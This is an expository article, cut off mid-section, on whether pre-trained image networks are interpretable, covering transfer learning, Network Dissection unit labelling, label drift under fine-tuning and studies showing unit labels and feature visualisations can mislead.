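# Whether pre-trained features make deep networks interpretable, and how to test it

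## What is being claimed when a pre-trained network is called interpretable

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a diagnosis, through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training on examples sets the numbers that govern those steps. Most people now start with a network that somebody has already trained on a large general dataset, a step called *pre-training*, and adapt it to their own task. Some of them also claim that such a network is easier to understand than one might fear, because the numbers it computes already have recognisable meanings, so that one goes up for fur, for example, and another for wheels. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "understand" means. A doctor who has to defend a diagnosis needs to understand more than a researcher who is curious about what a network has learned, but people use the word *interpretable*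 in both cases.

### Layers, activations and units

The steps come in layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer before using adjustable weights and passes the results on. An *activation* is the number that a part of the network outputs for a given input. Convolutional networks, long the standard kind for images, slide a bank of small filters across the picture, and each filter produces its own grid of activations, called a channel. The layer's output is therefore a block of numbers with a height, a width and a depth, where the depth is the number of filters. A *unit* is one channel, or one neuron in a network without channels, whose activation a researcher can record by itself. A *feature* is a unit, or a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted mixture of many units), that responds to some property of the input.

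In the usual picture, early layers tend to respond to edges, blobs and changes in contrast, middle layers to textures and repeated motifs, and deep layers to whatever best separates the classes. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) gives this picture in a short primer, but warns that a single filter in a trained network typically does not match one human concept, because the evidence is spread over many channels and layers.

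*Transfer* means reusing a pre-trained network on a new task. The engineer removes the last layer, which sorts inputs into the old classes, keeps the rest as the *backbone*, and adds a small new classifier, the *head*. The engineer can then keep the backbone's weights *frozen* and train only the head, or continue training some or all of the backbone's weights too, which is called *fine-tuning*. Fine-tuning many weights on few examples risks memorising the examples, so people often freeze the backbone when they have little data.

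For images, the usual starting point has been ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, called pre-training on it the de facto standard in computer vision, and their results show why. A network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to find objects in another set of photographs scored 58.3 out of 100, while earlier work had reported 41.3 for a network trained from random weights. For classifying scenes, the corresponding scores were 52.2 and 35.7.

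### How far features carry over

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured the reuse layer by layer in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They randomly split the ImageNet classes into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. Then they copied the first *n* layers of the A network, froze them, added new random layers on top and trained those on B. They counted the copied layers as *general* if this hybrid did as well as a network trained only on B, and as *specific* to A to the extent that it did worse. As a control, they also froze the first *n* layers of the B network and trained new upper layers on B, where any loss could not come from a change of task.

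The network trained wholly on B classified 62.5% of its test images correctly. Transferring the first two layers from A caused almost no loss in accuracy, transferring the third caused a small loss, and transferring layers four to seven caused a larger one. A control that reused layers on the task they were trained on separates two causes of this loss. Around layers three to five, accuracy fell even in the control, because neighbouring layers had adapted to one another in ways that new upper layers could not relearn. By layers six and seven this effect had faded, and most of the loss came from features too closely fitted to A.

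Yosinski and colleagues then made the two tasks as different as ImageNet allows, with 551 classes of man-made things in one and 449 natural classes in the other. By the final copied layer, performance had dropped 25%, compared with 8% for the random split. Features from the distant task still beat random, untrained filters, whose performance fell over the first two layers and was near chance from the third. The network with three random layers failed to converge, so random filters might have done better with other training settings. When the copied layers were allowed to keep learning, the hybrids from the random split did 1.6% better on average than networks trained on B alone, and extra training time did not explain the gain.

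So a pre-trained network does contain something reusable, even for a remote task. But "general" here means useful for a second task. Measuring this involves no human interpretation, so a feature can be general even if nobody can say what it responds to. Some of the benefit of transfer does not come from the features at all. *Transfusion*, a study of medical images by Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, describes gains that come only from the scale of the pre-trained weights, and *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019) reports that starting from transferred weights makes training smoother and more stable. The finding about layers is also a problem for anyone who wants to interpret a transferred network, because the later layers, where one would hope to find features for objects and body parts instead of edges, are the most closely fitted to the original task.

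### The claim in print

The strongest claim, that pre-training alone makes a network inherently interpretable, is hard to find stated explicitly. Researchers mostly use "inherently interpretable" for other kinds of models. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) applies it to rule sets, decision trees and linear models, and classes deep networks as opaque. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for models with interpretability built into their training, and argues that without such a signal a network adopts whatever internal geometry minimises its error. *B-cosification* (2024) presents a way to convert existing pre-trained networks into inherently interpretable ones, which would be unnecessary if pre-training had already made them so.

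Weaker versions of this claim are common in applied work. In *Understanding the black-box*, Qamar and Bawany (2023) used three pre-trained networks to build classifiers for 131 kinds of fruit and vegetable, reaching about 98% accuracy. They examined five images with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input, and concluded that each model's predictions were "interpretable and understandable" because they were based on relevant parts of the image. The paper also repeatedly calls deep networks black boxes. Medical papers tend to pair a pre-trained classifier with heat maps that highlight the regions of an image that contributed most to the output. *Transfer learning with fuzzy decision support for multi-class lung disease classification* says that such maps, together with a set of fuzzy rules, provide "transparent decision-making processes".

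Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025) make the strongest version of the claim in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability*, where they define an Inherent Interpretability Score for pre-trained networks. They assemble a library of concepts, each a word, a phrase or a group of image patches, and find a direction in activation space for each concept. They then replace an image's activations with its scores on those concepts, set the weakest scores to zero, and train a new linear classifier on the rest. Dividing this classifier's accuracy by that of a classifier trained on the original activations shows how much accuracy the concept scores preserve. The Inherent Interpretability Score is the average of this ratio over every degree of sparsity, from keeping all concepts to keeping none. Across 14 networks, more accurate backbones tended to score higher, most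 clearly within one family of designs.

That is a real result, but the score measures retained accuracy, so it can rise without anyone recognising a concept. Shen and colleagues also note that the score is high at the very beginning of training, when both classifiers are about equally bad. Counts of labelled units offer some separate support. *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention* (2022) reports 219 concepts in a network pre-trained on ImageNet and 150 in an equally accurate network that started from random weights. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the extended paper on that method for labelling single units, reports that networks with more concept detectors also tend to have features that classify better.

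Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how well people could understand individual features. Participants saw examples of what a feature responds to, then either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image or described it in words. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, features from an ordinary network trained on labelled images scored 86, while those from four newer general-purpose foundation models of matched size scored between 71 and about 80. A network's accuracy on downstream tasks did not predict its score, which is evidence against the idea that more capable backbones are easier to interpret. DINOv2 came last on the clicking task, even though people described its features more confidently than those of the other foundation models. All the networks in the study count as pre-trained, so it compares kinds of pre-training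 and does not show whether pre-trained features are more interpretable than those of a network without pre-training.

### Four claims under one word

Shen and colleagues and Colin and colleagues can both be right, because they measured different things. "This pre-trained network is interpretable" can mean any of the following:

1. Its features are *legible*: a person can describe correctly in words what they respond to.
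2. Properties that matter for the task are *decodable*: a *probe*, meaning a separate classifier trained on the frozen activations, can predict them.
3. The model *uses* the features: removing or changing one alters the output in the way its label predicts.
4. A person can follow the whole decision from input to output.

Colin and colleagues tested legibility, while the Inherent Interpretability Score is closer to a measure of decodability. Neither directly addresses use or comes close to addressing the fourth claim.

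A real model shows how far apart the four are. Okur, Baykal and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Deep Convolutional Networks for Automated Diagnosis*, set out to detect detached retinas in dogs from 2,000 photographs of the back of the eye. They took three backbones pre-trained on ImageNet, froze them and trained a new head on each. Their best backbone, ResNet50V2, ends in 2,048 channels. The head averages each channel over the image, which leaves a list of 2,048 numbers, *a*, and computes the probability of detachment as

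p = σ(w · a + b),

where *w* holds one weight per channel, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The examples that follow are hypothetical, but the arithmetic is that of the real head.

Suppose that one of the 2,048 units responds to dogs' muzzles. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, and training to tell them apart would favour such a unit. Anyone who saw the photographs that excite it most would name it correctly. On a picture of a retina it may do nothing at all. A backbone could be full of units like this, every one of them legible, and carry too little about retinas for any classifier to find a detachment. Decodability is a separate matter that somebody has to check, and here the head itself does the checking, since a classifier on frozen activations is a probe. With ResNet50V2 it got 89% of the validation images right. With VGG16, an older backbone pre-trained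 on the same ImageNet, it got 62%, when answering "healthy" every time would have scored 60%. (VGG16 might have done better with longer training.)

Suppose a second probe can predict from the same numbers whether the photograph shows a fold in the retina, a sign that a vet would look for. The head might still make its diagnosis without using the fold. The photographs came from three clinics and two models of camera, and if one clinic saw more detachments, the colour cast of its camera would also predict the diagnosis. Okur and colleagues followed good practice by keeping each dog's pictures on one side of the split between training and validation, but both sides drew on the same clinics, so a high validation score would not expose this shortcut. Suppose that photographs with a fold differ from those without one along a direction *v* in activation space. Moving the activations a distance *t*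 along *v* changes the head's sum by *t*(w · v). If w · v is zero, a probe can still detect the fold, but the fold does not affect the head's diagnosis.

If w · v is large and positive, and editing the fold out of the activations lowers the probability of detachment, as the label implies, then the model uses the feature. But its decision is still a sum of 2,048 weighted terms, most of them unlabeled, and each term is the result of a calculation about fifty layers deep with over 23 million weights. Knowing that the fold counted is therefore not enough to explain why the model gave this answer for this dog.

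The claims do not form a strict hierarchy. A network can use a direction that nobody can name, and a probe can recover a property from hundreds of units even when none of them is interpretable alone. Heat maps do not fit any of the claims well, because they mark a place in the image without identifying the property found there. Okur and colleagues drew heat maps for correctly classified images to confirm that the networks focused on clinically relevant regions. They did not include the one in nine validation images that the best model misclassified, where the influence of a camera artefact would be most likely to show.

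### Lipton's distinction

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the word, and he sorted its uses into two families. A *post-hoc explanation* is produced after training by a separate method applied to the model, and may take the form of a heat map, a caption, or a list of similar past cases. It can be useful even if it reveals little about how the model works. Lipton observed that people explain themselves this way too, and that the process by which they decide may be distinct from the one by which they explain. *Transparency* concerns the model's mechanism itself, and Lipton distinguished three senses of it.

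*Simulatability* applies to the whole model and requires that a person could take the input and the weights and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. The retina model fails this test. *Decomposability* applies to the parts and requires that each input, weight and calculation have an intuitive explanation. Legible features would help here. If all 2,048 channels had correct names, the head's weights would show how much each named thing counts for or against detachment, although the backbone would stay as obscure as before. *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution; for deep networks, Lipton wrote, nobody could guarantee in advance that training would work on a new problem. When the backbone is frozen, the new head is a linear model with a well-understood training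 problem, but it relies on features whose own training had no such guarantee.

Lipton argued that a linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also thought deep networks had an advantage in post-hoc explanation, because they learn rich representations that people can visualise, describe in words or group into clusters. The claim that pre-trained features make networks interpretable is probably most defensible if it means that those features give explanatory methods useful representations to work with. But Lipton cautioned that a method tuned to satisfy its audience can produce plausible but misleading explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has since argued that high-stakes decisions call for transparent models instead of post-hoc explanations.

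His three terms are still used, though their meanings have shifted somewhat. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, ranks them so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) credits its categories to Lipton among others, but takes algorithmic transparency to mean that the mathematical path from input to output can be examined. A deep network whose weights anyone can download arguably meets that definition, though it does not meet Lipton's.

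## Putting labels on single units

The simplest way to check whether activations have recognisable meaning is to look for a word that describes what each unit responds to. Researchers first did this by eye, studying the image patches that activated a unit most strongly, but this is slow for a large network with thousands of units. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, automated the process. It produced some of the best early evidence that pre-trained features are interpretable. An experiment using the method also showed that a network can lose most of its interpretable units and stay just as accurate.

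### How Network Dissection labels a unit

The method needs pictures already labelled with what they show and where. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* describes Broden, a collection that merges five older datasets and covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. Labels for scenes and textures apply to the whole picture.

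Labelling a unit then takes five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's grid of activations. The network needs no further training.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its image and mark the pixels where the activation is above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that the unit marks and the concept also covers, and divide by the pixels that fall under either. This ratio is the *intersection over union*, or IoU.
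5. Take the concept with the highest ratio. If the ratio is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector of that concept.

In symbols, if *M* is the set of pixels that the unit marks and *L* the set that the concept covers, added up over the images,

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

A layer's score, which the paper calls the number of *unique detectors*, is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector. Ten units that detect dogs add one to the count.

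Suppose a unit marks 400 pixels in the whole collection, horses cover 600, and 40 pixels are in both. The union is 400 + 600 − 40 = 960 pixels, so the score is 40/960 = 0.042 and the unit counts as a horse detector. Yet 90% of the pixels it marks are not horse, and it misses 93% of the horse pixels.

The cut-off is more reasonable than this example suggests. A unit that marks only 0.5% of all pixels cannot cover much of a common concept. If the concept fills 10% of the pixels, a unit that marks nothing else still scores only 0.05. For a concept that fills 0.5% of the pixels, a unit that marked its pixels at random would score about 0.0025, a sixteenth of the cut-off. The best detectors for buses and aeroplanes scored above 0.25, far more than the minimum. The paper reports that moving the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but leaves the ranking of networks stable. The count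 is therefore a fair way to compare networks, though the label on any one unit may be quite weak.

The threshold in step 2 affects which label a unit gets. In the paper's example, one unit is sensitive to paintings and another to horses, but with a looser threshold the best match for both is the colour brown. A unit's label therefore describes its strongest half-percent of responses and may not fit the rest.

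People agreed with the automatic labels fairly often. For AlexNet, an early convolutional network, raters looked at the image patches that activated each unit most and voted on whether a phrase described them. In the last convolutional layer, conv5, they had already accepted human-written descriptions for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, 71% of votes approved the automatic labels and 91% approved the human-written ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

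### Rotating a layer

Single units need not mean anything. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so a network could spread every property over all its units and work equally well. Earlier researchers claimed that random mixtures of units are as interpretable as the units themselves.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* tests this on the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes in Places, a large collection of photographs. The experimenters applied a random rotation to the 256 activations at each image position, so that each new "unit" was a weighted mixture of all 256 old ones. Using Network Dissection, they found 80% fewer unique detectors among the mixtures than among the original units. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The number also fell clearly in ten repetitions each on networks trained on ImageNet and on a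 later version of Places.

Rotation loses no information, because a second rotation can undo it. Suppose the original network computes *g(f(x))*, where *f* is everything up to conv5 and *g* is the rest. If a rotation *Q* changes the output of *f* to *r = Qf(x)*, then computing *g(Qᵀr)* gives exactly the same answers as the original network. To test whether a network could also learn from the rotated output, the experimenters froze the lower layers, then reset and retrained the upper ones. The retrained network classified 51.9% of images correctly without the rotation and 51.7% with it, compared with 50.3% for the original network.

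This result supports the idea that units have meanings, at least in these networks. If automatic labelling worked equally well for any direction, the rotated layer would have scored as well as the original. Training must have aligned some concepts with individual units.

But it also means that nobody can infer legibility from performance. Two networks with identical outputs have the same accuracy, even if one has five times as many unique detectors as the other. The reverse inference fails too, because a linear probe can decode everything after the rotation that it could before, although most of the labelled units are gone. Finding few legible units in a backbone is therefore little evidence about whether it carries the information the new task needs.

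### Which training gives more detectors

The number of unique detectors varies considerably with the task a network learned. Networks trained on Places had more than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains several objects that help to identify it. The paper also examined twelve networks with *self-supervised* training, which uses puzzles made from unlabelled images or video, such as restoring the colours of a grey photograph or putting the pieces of a photograph back in order. These networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. The network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never received colour as input. Units seem to reflect what the original task needed, so a backbone starts a new task with detectors suited to its old one.

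Those networks are old, and self-supervised training has improved greatly since, but it has not clearly produced units that are easier to interpret. DINOv2, a self-supervised model, came last in Colin and colleagues' clicking task.

Small changes in training can also affect the number of detectors. *Batch normalisation* rescales the activations in each layer during training, which speeds up learning. Adding it to AlexNet raised accuracy from about 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors. The paper suggests that rescaling may make it easier for the network to rotate its own axes as it learns, with much the same effect as the deliberate rotation. Starting from different random weights made little difference.

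Deeper designs had more unique detectors, with ResNet first and AlexNet last. According to the paper, however, this count may favour large networks, since a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. VGG ranks first when the count is divided by the number of units.

The best support for the claim about pre-trained features is that networks with more unique object detectors tended to classify images from other datasets more accurately. The experimenters tested this by training a linear classifier on activations from each network's last convolutional layer for three other datasets, two of scenes and one of objects. This gives some hope that the same backbone can provide both interpretable units and accurate classification after transfer.

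The type of training could account for much of the correlation, because the networks fall into two clusters, with the self-supervised ones low on both measures and the supervised ones high on both. For objects, the best features came from a ResNet trained on ImageNet, even though the same design trained on Places had more object detectors. The rotation experiment also rules out the most direct explanation, that features transfer well because single units are legible, since a linear classifier of the kind used here should do equally well on rotated activations. More likely, learning to tell many objects apart produces both useful features and units that match the names of objects.

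### How labels mislead

Network Dissection can only assign labels from Broden, which may not include the right one. A unit for the corner of a room gets no label because Broden has no such concept, and a unit for one particular kind of chair leg may overlap too little with "chair" to get that label. This is a serious problem for transferred models. Broden draws on everyday scenes, objects and surfaces, so a unit in the dog-retina model that responded to folds would at best get the name of some texture or colour.

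*Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention* widens the choice of labels by learning a mapping from activations to a space of word meanings, so it can propose words that nobody used to annotate the images. For the last block of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, raters accepted its first word for fewer than half of the units (46%), compared with 24% for Network Dissection.

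**The label may depend on the dataset.** People often name a unit after the few inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on an early pre-trained language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They collected about 625,000 sentences from four sources and looked at the ten from each source that most activated a given neuron. The model stayed the same, but what neuron 221 seemed to respond to varied with the source. On questions from the website Quora, it seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, while those from novels described people pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

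Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space, about the same rate as for neurons.

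Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to several causes. The four sources occupy separate regions of the model's activation space, so the furthest sentences in any direction differ from source to source. Sentences about similar things also lie close together, so the top ten often share a subject even if the direction has nothing to do with it. Some annotators also saw patterns more readily than others. A small share of neuron-word pairs did show a real pattern, with the word becoming steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose in all four sources. Top examples would have revealed few of these patterns, and Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing any label on several datasets.

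The BERT result on random directions seems to contradict the rotation experiment. This could reflect a difference between language and vision, since the models differ, but the tests differ too. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* describes a mixture of units that looked like a highly consistent head detector from its top patches but had a low overlap score over the whole of Broden. It is much easier to find ten good examples than a match over thousands of images. Labels are also hard to carry over when a network is reused, because transfer changes the dataset by definition. A unit that deserves the label "muzzle" on ImageNet may need a different one on photographs of retinas.

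**A synthetic image may show something that real inputs never trigger.** One can start from random noise, instead of searching a dataset, and adjust the pixels until the unit's activation is as high as possible. The result, a *feature visualisation*, is supposed to show what the unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) rigged the network Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet, to show how easily this goes wrong. They added a small classifier that recognises synthetic images and switches the unit to a different source in response. A unit for feathers then still responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another trick, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualisation without changing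 accuracy.

Few people will use a rigged network, so Geirhos and colleagues' experiment on an ordinary Inception-V1 is more worrying. They visualised the last-layer unit for each class and fed each picture back through the network. If the picture for "cat" shows what makes the network classify an image as a cat, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, a class's picture produced activations about as different from those for photographs of that class as photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

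Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what visualisations of a unit can guarantee. Suppose a user knows exactly which inputs give a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. For any rule that predicts the unit's other activations from this information, some network fits the same information but makes the rule wrong by at least half the unit's range. No rule therefore has a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint. This worst-case result does not show that every visualisation of a real unit is useless. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

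**A label may fail on ordinary images.** In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people can predict a unit's responses. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that hardly did, then judged which of two new images would excite it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The study covered 767 units in nine networks and collected over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed its quality checks.

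With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on between about a million and 400 million images, but neither more weights nor more images improved people's accuracy. GoogLeNet, by then almost ten years old, was as legible as the newer networks. Synthetic examples helped less than photographs for every network on which the study tried them. One finding supports large-scale pre-training. In two networks trained on 400 million images, later layers were more legible than early ones, and this trend was much weaker in the same designs trained on ImageNet alone.

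The 80% came from the easiest possible test, in which the two new images were the ones in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues drew them from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead, scores fell sharply for photographs and almost to chance for synthetic examples. Those responses are still strong, just outside the top half-percent that Network Dissection uses. A classifier on top of the backbone is not limited to the strongest responses. The head in the retina model averages each channel over the whole image, weak responses included, so a unit can influence a diagnosis through activations that its label does not describe.

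These findings do not contradict Network Dissection's report that deeper networks have more unique detectors, because a network can contain detectors for more concepts without its typical unit becoming easier to understand.

**The meaning may belong to a group of units.** *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (Gilboa and Gur-Ari, 2019) compared networks with 20 and 2,048 neurons in their second-to-last layer. Both classified handwritten digits with 99.0% accuracy. Synthetic images made to activate single neurons somewhat resembled digits in the narrow network but were unrecognisable in the wide one. In the wide network, images made to activate combinations of many neurons were clear, and showed sevens with and without a crossbar separately.

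The wide networks also transferred better. In one test, Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained networks to recognise how far a digit had been shifted sideways, then froze them and trained a new last layer to recognise the digit itself. Extra width made little difference to the first task but greatly improved performance on the second. Part of the gain came from removing a bottleneck, since the narrower networks had fewer neurons than the images had pixels. If the result holds more widely, backbones that transfer better may have less legible units, the opposite of what the correlation with object detectors suggests.

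That evidence is fairly thin. The datasets were small, and the judgements of legibility rest on synthetic images, about which Geirhos and colleagues raised doubts. Network Dissection also found more unique detectors after tripling the width of AlexNet's conv5, although widening it further had no significant effect. But further support comes from *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention*, which reports very poor results from labelling a unit by its own activations alone, and better results when it also uses other units that respond at the same places in the image. It attributes this to many units capturing a feature together. A network may even represent more features than it has units by letting the features overlap, an idea known as *superposition*.

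### Automatic labelling since 2025

Newer methods use language models to write the labels, which makes it easy to label every unit in a network but hard for anyone to read all the results. Scoring labels has therefore become as important as finding them. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) put the scoring methods of 19 earlier studies into one mathematical framework and tested 18 scores.

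They start with a small example of six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that responds only to the three pets. The table gives three scores for each possible label.

| Label | Share of the unit's responses that fit the label | Share of the label's images that excite the unit | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
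| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Showing people the images that excite a unit most and asking whether the label fits measures only the first of these scores. For a unit that detects pets, that score cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat", so finding the right label requires the overlap.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks. One randomly deletes half of a correct concept's labels, making the concept too narrow, and the other adds labels, making it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union (Network Dissection's score), and the classifier scores F1 and area under the precision-recall curve. Passing is only a minimum requirement, and it doesn't fix the problem of a low cut-off. Oikarinen and colleagues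 also recommend scoring a label on different data from the data used to find it.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, April 2026) labels units without a fixed vocabulary. It starts with a list of ImageNet class names and the unit's response to each. A language model reads the list and proposes a new concept, an image generator makes five realistic pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a broader concept that sums up the top three, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the label. One unit that first matched "pool table" responded more strongly to "weightlifting". *LINE* reports that, on average, 25% of the concepts were new ones that predefined vocabularies had missed.

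Average activation doesn't penalize a label for being too narrow. In the pet example, if a unit responds equally to dogs and cats, "dog" scores as high as "pet". Reported comparisons between labelling methods also depend on the measure used. AUC is the chance that a generated picture of the labelled concept activates the unit more than a comparison picture does. On a ResNet-50 trained on Places, LINE had an AUC of 0.94 and an older method, Describe-and-Dissect, had 0.84. But AUC failed Oikarinen and colleagues' checks. The correlation between a unit's activations and how well each image matches the unit's label passed them, and on that measure Describe-and-Dissect scored higher, with 0.057 to LINE's 0.036. On the same architecture trained on ImageNet, LINE had the higher correlation, with 0.081 to 0.066.

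All of these correlations are close to zero. This is partly expected, because most images do not contain any given concept and another model, rather than a person, judged how well each image matched. Still, a label can pick out images that strongly activate a unit yet predict very little about its activation on an average photograph.

Open vocabularies could matter most for specialised tasks, which Broden's labels don't cover. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which gives the labelling model contrasting examples as well as images that excite the unit, includes a case study on photographs of skin lesions. There it switches to an image-and-text model adapted to skin lesions, because what the labelling model has learned about the subject limits how good its labels can be. A general-purpose labeller might never produce the label "retinal fold" for a unit in the dog-retina model, and a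 vet would still have to check any label on photographs of retinas.

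## Following the labels through fine-tuning

New images can make a label unreliable even if the backbone is frozen. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a unit may respond differently to the same image. Published labels can be reused for a fine-tuned network only if this is rare. And if fine-tuning replaced all the original features, pre-training would give little reason to expect the network to be easier to interpret than one trained from random weights.

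### From ImageNet to Places and back

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* describes a direct test. The experimenters fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet to recognise the scenes in Places, and a Places-trained AlexNet to classify ImageNet images. They labelled the 256 units of conv5 before fine-tuning, at several points during it, and afterwards. They used the Broden images each time, so any change in a unit's label had to come from the weights.

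After fine-tuning from ImageNet to Places, 139 units (54%) ended with the same concept they started with. In the other direction, 135 units (53%) did. Someone who labelled the ImageNet network, fine-tuned it on Places and kept the old labels would have outdated labels for 117 units, and could not tell which ones without labelling the units again.

The experimenters sorted these 117 units by what the old and new concepts had in common.

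| Similarity between old and new concept | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| No clear pattern | 8 |

Unit 15 started as a detector of white dogs. During fine-tuning its best label changed to "white", then to "crystalline", and finally to "waterfall". Two other units went from detecting dogs to detecting horses and cows, which makes sense because Places includes pastures and corrals. When the experimenters fine-tuned the Places network on ImageNet, which includes many breeds of dog, several units became dog detectors. One of them had earlier responded to hair.

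For 96 of the 117 units, then, a similarity of shape, texture or colour carried over. Fine-tuning seems to preserve some of the visual qualities a unit responds to while changing the things it responds to. That helps with the new task but makes the unit harder for people to interpret, because they find the names of things the most useful labels. It also casts some doubt on the original labels, since "white dog" may have been only the nearest name in Broden for a unit that responded mostly to a pale texture.

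Changing the task may not account for all 117 label changes, because some of the units might have changed labels even if training had continued on ImageNet. The experiment has no control like the one Yosinski and colleagues used, in which the task stayed the same. Labels also change during ordinary training. In an AlexNet learning Places from scratch, one unit detected roads before it detected cars, and another detected roads before it detected aeroplanes.

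The number of unique object detectors also changed. It fell at first and then kept rising in the network fine-tuned from ImageNet to Places, and slowly fell in the one fine-tuned from Places to ImageNet. Training on Places produces more detectors than training on ImageNet, so both networks ended up moving towards what their new task would produce. A backbone with many object detectors may therefore lose some of them during fine-tuning, even while it gets better at the task.

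### Counting concepts with and without pre-training

Testing whether pre-training makes a network more legible requires a comparison with a network that was not pre-trained. *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention* compares two ResNet-18 networks, one starting from ImageNet weights and the other from random weights. Both learned to recognise the objects in MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object, and they reached comparable accuracy. The paper's labelling method, LaViSE, yielded 219 concepts for the pre-trained network and 150 for the other.

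This supports the claim, and more strongly than a comparison between a good network and a poor one would, because the networks' accuracy was matched. LaViSE also does not find meaning in every network. In an untrained network, its top five words recovered 0.9% of the annotated concepts that overlapped with the units' responses, compared with 22.6% in a network trained on ImageNet.

But the comparison used only one network of each kind. The gap of 69 concepts might be larger than the normal variation between training runs, since Network Dissection found that different random starting weights made little difference to the number of detectors. That paper used a different labelling method on a different network, though, so the comparison needs repeating with several networks from each starting point.

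Some of the words are also likely to be wrong. For a ResNet-18 on MS COCO, human raters accepted LaViSE's first word for 70% of units. If errors were equally common in both networks, the one with pre-training would still have more correct concepts, but we can't tell from the two totals whether they were. MS COCO has only 80 object categories, so at least 139 of the 219 concepts cannot be category names. They may describe other things the network responds to, such as colours, materials or parts of a scene. With an open vocabulary, near-synonyms may also be counted as separate concepts.

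Even with perfect labels, a count of concepts measures variety, not what share of the units a person could name, how well each name predicts the unit's response, or whether the output depends on any of the units. Some of the extra concepts may be left over from ImageNet and irrelevant to the new task. Someone choosing between two backbones would learn more by counting the relevant concepts that pass a human check after training on the new task.

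### Deep layers on tissue and faces

How fine-tuning changes the deep layers seems to depend on the new images. In *Visualizing and Interpreting Feature Reuse of Pretrained CNNs for Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Muller (2019) fine-tuned an ImageNet network on 24,775 small patches from microscope images of lymph nodes, some containing breast cancer. The network learned to tell tumour from healthy tissue with 87% accuracy on validation patches. They made feature visualisations of individual channels before and after fine-tuning.

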